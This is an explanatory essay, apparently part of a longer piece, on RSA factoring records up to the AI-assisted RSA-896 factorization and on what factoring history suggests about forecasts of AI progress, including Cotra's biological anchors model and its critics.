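*Integer Factoring Records*, a list kept by the French computer science laboratory LORIA, gives RSA-250 as the record from February 2020. That record stood for six and a half years, until Eric Lu of Cognition, the company that makes the AI coding agent Devin, announced the factors of the 862-bit RSA-260 on 3 September 2026 (Cook, 2026, *New RSA number factored*). Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit RSA-896 with the company's AI model Claude, according to his own note, *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026).

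Both men started from CADO-NFS, the open-source program used to factor RSA-250, which its developers had written for ordinary processors. Devin helped Lu write and run GPU versions of the sieving and the linear algebra that follows it. Scientific American at first reported that Lu seemed to have used no AI, but Cognition's account of 9 September described Devin's work. For the second record, Weis similarly used Claude to adapt existing software for GPUs, according to Eisele (2026) in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. *Is RSA broken?*, an unofficial website that tracks the records, calls the results "faster engineering, not a math break". The agents did programming and operating work that specialists could have done, and the method remained the number field sieve.

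Factoring RSA-260 took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth an estimated $400,000 at market prices, and Lu ran it on spare capacity in Cognition's clusters. For RSA-896, Weis used up to 2,048 GPUs over ten days, or about 30 GPU-years in total, which would be worth roughly $900,000 at Lu's price. Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that Weis's machines were also otherwise idle. RSA Security, which had published the challenge numbers, once offered $75,000 for RSA-896. Even with 2026 equipment, anyone who had to rent the machines would have lost money on the prize, which may be why RSA-896 was not factored until someone with a large idle cluster took it on.

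On 12 November Lu also factored RSA-270, which has 270 digits like RSA-896 but is slightly smaller. RSA-896 was still the record on 1 December.

Factoring a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much work as factoring RSA-896, by the tracker's estimate. At the same price, it would cost some $27 million, which a large company could afford. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind, working with cryptographers, found a cheaper way to factor 1,024-bit keys and another to forge signatures made with them. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Nobody has published the factors of RSA-1024, the challenge number of that length, so the forecasts for 2004 and 2018 have still not come true.

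The tracker estimates that factoring RSA-2048 would take about a trillion GPU-years. Like Rivest's 1977 figure, this is an estimate of running time, and according to the site it is only an order of magnitude. It leaves out memory and communication, among other things.

### LCS35 and the quantum estimates

Rivest made another long-range estimate in 1999, for a puzzle called LCS35 that he designed to take 35 years. The solver starts with 2 and squares it about 80 trillion times, each time keeping the remainder on division by a 2,048-bit semiprime. Each squaring uses the previous result, so a thousand computers are no faster than one. Someone who knows the semiprime's two prime factors can skip nearly all the work, but nobody else has found a shortcut.

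This design prevented extra machines from speeding up the work, as they had with RSA-129, and no better method was found. The forecast therefore depended only on how fast a computer could run a single chain of calculations. Rivest allowed for faster chips but underestimated the improvement. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved the puzzle in April 2019 after about three and a half years on an ordinary desktop processor. A second group finished weeks later after only two months on specialised hardware. The puzzle lasted 20 years instead of 35, which was a clear error but far smaller than the one in 1977, which came from assuming the wrong factoring method.

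Estimates for quantum computers have changed much more, though nobody has built such a machine. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a fast factoring algorithm for a computer made of qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits. Real qubits make frequent errors, and correcting them takes many extra qubits. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that a machine with 20 million of these imperfect qubits could factor a 2,048-bit RSA number in eight hours. In 2025 Gidney lowered the estimate to fewer than a million qubits running for less than a week. In February 2026 researchers at Iceberg Quantum, an Australian company, proposed a design with fewer than 100,000 qubits.

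The requirement fell by a factor of 200 in less than seven years through theoretical improvements in arithmetic and error correction. The three figures are not strictly comparable because the designs assume different hardware and running times. None of them is a forecast of when RSA will be broken, and the largest number that anyone has reliably factored with Shor's algorithm is still 21. NIST, the US standards agency, will nevertheless deprecate RSA after 2030 and disallow it after 2035 in the systems its standards govern.

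## What the episode is used to show about computing and AI

Schneier compares Guy's 80-digit forecast and Rivest's estimate of 40 quadrillion years with the 1994 factoring and concludes that "making predictions is foolish". Odlyzko drew a narrower lesson from much the same cases, that experts underestimate progress because they assume the method will not change. A third possible lesson is that forecasters should ignore running times and extend the trend in past records. The last two lessons also come up in debates about AI, where the evidence is the history of algorithms in general rather than RSA-129 itself.

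### Is prediction foolish?

Schneier makes a very confident prediction a few paragraphs before he calls predictions foolish. He writes that trying every possible key of a cipher with 256-bit keys will fail unless someone can make a computer out of "something other than matter". His reason is that changing a single bit takes at least kT of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. On an ideal computer as cold as outer space, a year of the sun's output would be enough to run a 187-bit counter through all its values, and the energy of a supernova would be enough for a 219-bit counter.

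This prediction still looks safe. It uses a physical limit on all machines instead of the imaginary machine in Rivest's estimate, but like his estimate, it assumes a particular method. Someone who found a weakness in the cipher would not have to try every key.

Anyone who chooses a key length has to make some prediction. In 1978 Rivest, Shamir and Adleman recommended 200-digit keys to leave a margin for developments they could not foresee, and nobody factored a 200-digit number of that kind until 2005. That recommendation held up much better than their confident prediction about RSA-129, which assumed there would be no such developments.

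### Would a trend have done better?

AI Impacts' *Progress in general purpose factoring* (2017) treats factoring as evidence about other algorithmic problems, "including problems in AI". AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, adapted most of the material from Katja Grace's 2013 report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*. The project wanted to know how smoothly performance improves, how much warning people get of rapid progress, and whether celebrated insights show up as jumps in the measurements. The page does not mention Rivest's estimate.

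From 1970 to 2009, the longest number that people could factor grew from about 20 digits to 232, an average of about 5.5 digits a year. The source page gives a rate of 4.5 for the half-century to 2017. From 1988 the rate was about 6 digits a year. Thirteen records followed the first one of 1988, on average one every 1.6 years, and the longest wait was four years. The last jump was the biggest, at 32 digits, which is a little over five years' progress at 6 digits a year. The number field sieve replaced the quadratic sieve during this period without an obvious change in the trend.

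A trend could have helped in 1977 only if it was based on what people knew then. The factoring record had risen from about 20 digits in 1964 to 45 in 1974, or 2.5 digits a year. A straight line through those points reaches 129 digits in about 2008. That forecast is 14 years too late, which is poor but far better than "never". A rate of 4.5 digits a year gives about 1993, but nobody could have known that rate in 1977, and RSA-129 is one of the factorizations used to calculate it.

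After 2009, the factoring record grew more slowly than the trend predicted. At 4.5 digits a year, it would have reached about 307 digits by September 2026, and at 6 a year, about 332. Two new records were set that month, RSA-260 and then the 270-digit RSA-896, but they brought the total growth since December 2009 to only 38 digits, or 2.3 a year.

A smooth line can bend like this partly because it combines changes in methods, machines and budgets. AI Impacts estimates that the computing used for record factorizations grew about ten-thousand-fold between 1990 and 2010, while the computing that a dollar could buy grew perhaps a hundred-thousand-fold. It leaves open how much of the progress came from hardware. A forecaster who extends the line assumes that the combined effect of these changes will continue the same trend, which is a weaker assumption than Rivest's assumption of a fixed method.

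### Counting the misses

The claim that experts underestimate computational progress is about a base rate, the share of expert forecasts that turn out too pessimistic. To support it, someone has to decide which forecasts to include before looking at the results, count accurate forecasts as well as wrong ones, and find cases that do not all depend on the same few events.

The factoring forecasts give very different answers depending on the class, with "too low" used as before.

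| Claims counted | Too low | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Odlyzko's list of 1995 | 4 | 4 |
| Running-time estimates only | 5 | 6 |
| Date forecasts made before 1994 | 3 | 3 |
| Date forecasts made after 1994 | 0 | 3 |
| All running-time estimates and date forecasts | 8 | 12 |

The six running-time estimates are Brillhart and Selfridge's, the one in Rivest's letter to Gardner, the three price columns Rivest gave in 1990, and Odlyzko's estimate for a 512-bit number. The early date forecasts are Jevons's, Guy's, and the MIT group's confidence that nobody would recover the message. The later ones are Odlyzko's, Schneier's and Brent's. The count uses Brent's date for 1,024 bits; his nearer date was right. Adding Odlyzko's forecast for 2^1024 + 1 and Rivest's for the LCS35 puzzle, both too low, brings the total to 10 out of 14.

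The table treats running-time estimates as forecasts, as retellings usually do. Some of them were much more accurate as estimates of running time, including Rivest's of 1977. Counting only the direction of each error also gives Odlyzko's fourfold error the same weight as the gap between 40 quadrillion years and less than a day.

The twelve cases are also not independent. Rivest made four of the forecasts alone and helped make a fifth. Better methods from the 1970s and 1980s explain most of the early misses, while the three late date forecasts were all too high because nobody found a successor to the number field sieve or paid for enough machines. The errors may have changed direction after 1994 partly because forecasters were correcting for RSA-129, but three forecasts that share one cause are weak evidence of that.

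Retelling distorts the count further. If half of all estimates are too low, and writers are ten times as likely to repeat those as the others, then ten of every eleven estimates a reader meets will be too low. Odlyzko's four cases were memorable partly because they had failed. The 1978 table by Rivest and his colleagues also gave quadrillions of years for a 300-digit number. Nobody has factored an ordinary semiprime of that length, but an estimate that has held up is less interesting to retell.

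Even a complete list would give a skewed picture of estimates of very long running times. Someone can show that an estimate of 40 quadrillion years was a bad forecast by finishing the job sooner, but no one can wait long enough to confirm it. The resolved cases therefore lean towards failure, however good the estimates are.

### Ten quadrillion dollars

The closest parallel in AI is a report by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She wanted to know when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, first estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. She measured this in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. For a neural network, her formula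 was

training FLOP = F × H × K·P^α.

Here F is the computing the finished system does per second of its own activity. Cotra set it at about 10^16 FLOP, ten times her central figure for the human brain. P is the number of adjustable parameters in the network, about 3 × 10^14. K·P^α is the number of rounds of experience a network of that size needs, according to a rule fitted to existing networks. H is the length of one round in seconds, which depends on how long the system must act before it can learn whether it did well. Cotra thought anything from one second to several years was plausible, and called H her biggest uncertainty. Her median estimate of the computing required ranges from about 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, depending on H.

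She also considered other "anchors" from biology. In *Biological Anchors* (2022), a summary of the report, Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, says they range from about 10^24 FLOP, for everything a human brain computes while growing up, to 10^41, for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. He works through the case of 10^33. A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so the training would have cost 10^16 dollars, or ten quadrillion.

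Like Rivest's 40 quadrillion years, this is an estimate of the computing a given method would need on given machines. Cotra, however, stated the assumptions that turned it into a date. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years. Better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. The result was a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

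### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the whole approach was mistaken. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) presents the objection as a dialogue with imagined versions of Open Philanthropy and earlier forecasters. He argues that the arrival date of human-level AI depends on how much computing people have, how much they know about building AI, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge, and that only the first can be graphed. A brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody expects human-level AI to appear as soon as a computer can draw 20 watts. He thinks counting a brain's computations is no more useful, because the first human-level AI will use computation differently from a brain. When a character in the dialogue calls the brain figure a base rate, Yudkowsky replies that a base rate has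 to come from things that are "sufficiently similar".

The same objection applies to Rivest's figure, since a more careful count of multiplications would have been no better guide to 1994.

One reply is that if new knowledge can only reduce the requirement, the estimate is at least an informative upper limit. Yudkowsky has his imagined Open Philanthropy make this point and grants it "some justice". He still argues that the estimate gives very little information about the date, and he thinks, for other reasons, that 2050 is too late. Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, took the upper-limit view in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. On this view, by the time someone can afford the approach the estimate assumes, that approach or a cheaper one will probably have worked.

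They mainly disagree about whether the approach that needs the most computation works at all. Yudkowsky suspected that a network like GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, would stop improving not far above that level however large anyone made it. Pollard's rho method, by contrast, will almost certainly find the factors if it runs long enough, so Rivest's figure was an upper limit on the time needed, though a useless one. Nobody could be as sure that training a brain-sized network would work.

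Carl Shulman defended the attention to hardware in the comments on Yudkowsky's post. He expected computing to explain more of the progress because it had grown by many powers of ten and the number of researchers by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether old methods could match new ones if given any reasonable amount of extra computing. Her example was an old game-search program against AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world's best players. Paul Christiano's figures for chess suggest that both had a point. Modern software would have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing, and modern hardware would have cut the cost far more than a thousandfold. But hardly any amount of computing would bring the 1995 software up to the standard of 2015. The split of credit between hardware and software therefore depends on the starting point, as it does for RSA-129.

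AI also has a long record of forecasts that predicted progress too early. Yudkowsky cites his own 1999 forecast of a self-improving AI in 2020. He also cites the roboticist Hans Moravec as projecting in 1988 that strong AI would arrive around 2010, though commenters who checked Moravec's book read it as giving a range up to 2030, or a date of 2028. These cases make it hard to say that computing experts generally underestimate progress, and people can disagree even about how wrong a forecast was.

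### The parameter that was wrong

By February 2026 Alexander no longer thought a date in the 2050s plausible. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors* (2026) he traces the error mainly to Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress, using data from the research group Epoch AI and John Crox's 2025 review of a later version of the model. Cotra was close on spending and the price of computing, but she expected better algorithms to make training about 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 per cent. With hardware and spending included, the effective computing behind the largest models grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Over six years that difference compounds to a factor of nearly 700, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of it on a logarithmic scale. Crox's recalculation with Epoch's numbers gives a date of 2030.

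Cotra had written that she spent less time on this number than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a study of image classifiers, in which the computing needed to match a 2012 system called AlexNet halved every 16 months. She also relied on Christiano's summary of Grace's report, which gave halving times of 13 to 36 months for six domains, including factoring. She chose a slower rate than the AlexNet one because researchers can improve faster on narrow tasks with clear benchmarks. Even the AlexNet rate, about 1.7-fold a year, is well below threefold.

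So the history of algorithms was available, but the rate of improvement it suggested was too slow. Factoring alone would not have given a clear rate, because its progress varied. By Odlyzko's figures, better methods halved the work for a number like RSA-129 about every 14 months between 1974 and 1994. The team that factored RSA-240 in 2019 estimated a three- to fourfold improvement since RSA-768 was factored ten years earlier, which means the work halved every five or six years.

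Alexander's explanation is that algorithms improve faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and that AlexNet's task was easy. Factoring shows how this can happen. According to the running-time formulas, switching from continued fractions to the quadratic sieve gives a speedup that grows with the size of the number, and is more than a thousand times larger at 129 digits than at 50. Someone who measured the speedup on 50-digit numbers would have badly underestimated it for RSA-129.

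The rate of algorithmic progress remains uncertain even in hindsight. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates for language models of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for tenfold or more. The much higher figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from tracking the cheapest model to reach each level of ability. Cotra's model used a single value for the rate. Alexander cites an objection from Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that this made the model's conclusions overconfident. The model gave less than a 10 per cent chance of a date as early as the median that Alexander considered current.

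Writers still disagree about whether this vindicates Yudkowsky. Alexander finds that no new paradigm overturned the calculation and that performance has mostly kept improving predictably with computing power, which also counts against Yudkowsky's guess that such networks would level off. He credits Yudkowsky with a different argument, that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first. *Contra Alexander's half defence of bio anchors* (2026) replies that a new method did arrive when developers began letting models compute for longer before answering. It estimates that training GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much computing as training GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each taken a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter there objects that the gain was worth about two years of progress and soon becomes too expensive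 to extend.

On either account, the AI forecast failed differently from the one about RSA-129. The MIT group did not expect a much better factoring method, whereas Cotra expected steady improvement but set the rate too low. Caution did not keep other forecasters from error either. According to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, the median participant in a group with strong forecasting records gave transformative AI a 3.75 per cent chance of arriving by 2070, although Cotra's model gave about 35 per cent when run with the group's own inputs.

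### Where the comparison breaks down

Progress in factoring can be measured exactly, in digits, and a formula relates the number of digits to the work required, but AI has no equivalent. MIRI's 60-fold figure depends on a composite index of test scores and on subjective weights for different levels of ability, and other reasonable choices give much lower rates.

The people who attacked RSA-129 also knew they had to produce two primes, which anyone could check by multiplying them. "Transformative AI" has no such test, and forecasters who agree about every trend in computing can still disagree by decades about when it will arrive because they have different systems in mind. Cotra's range for the length of a training round is enough by itself to change the computing required by a factor of ten million.

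Factoring one number does little to help with the next, whereas AI can help build better AI. Tom Davidson added this feedback to Cotra's model in 2023, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. The factoring records provide no way to estimate the size of this feedback.
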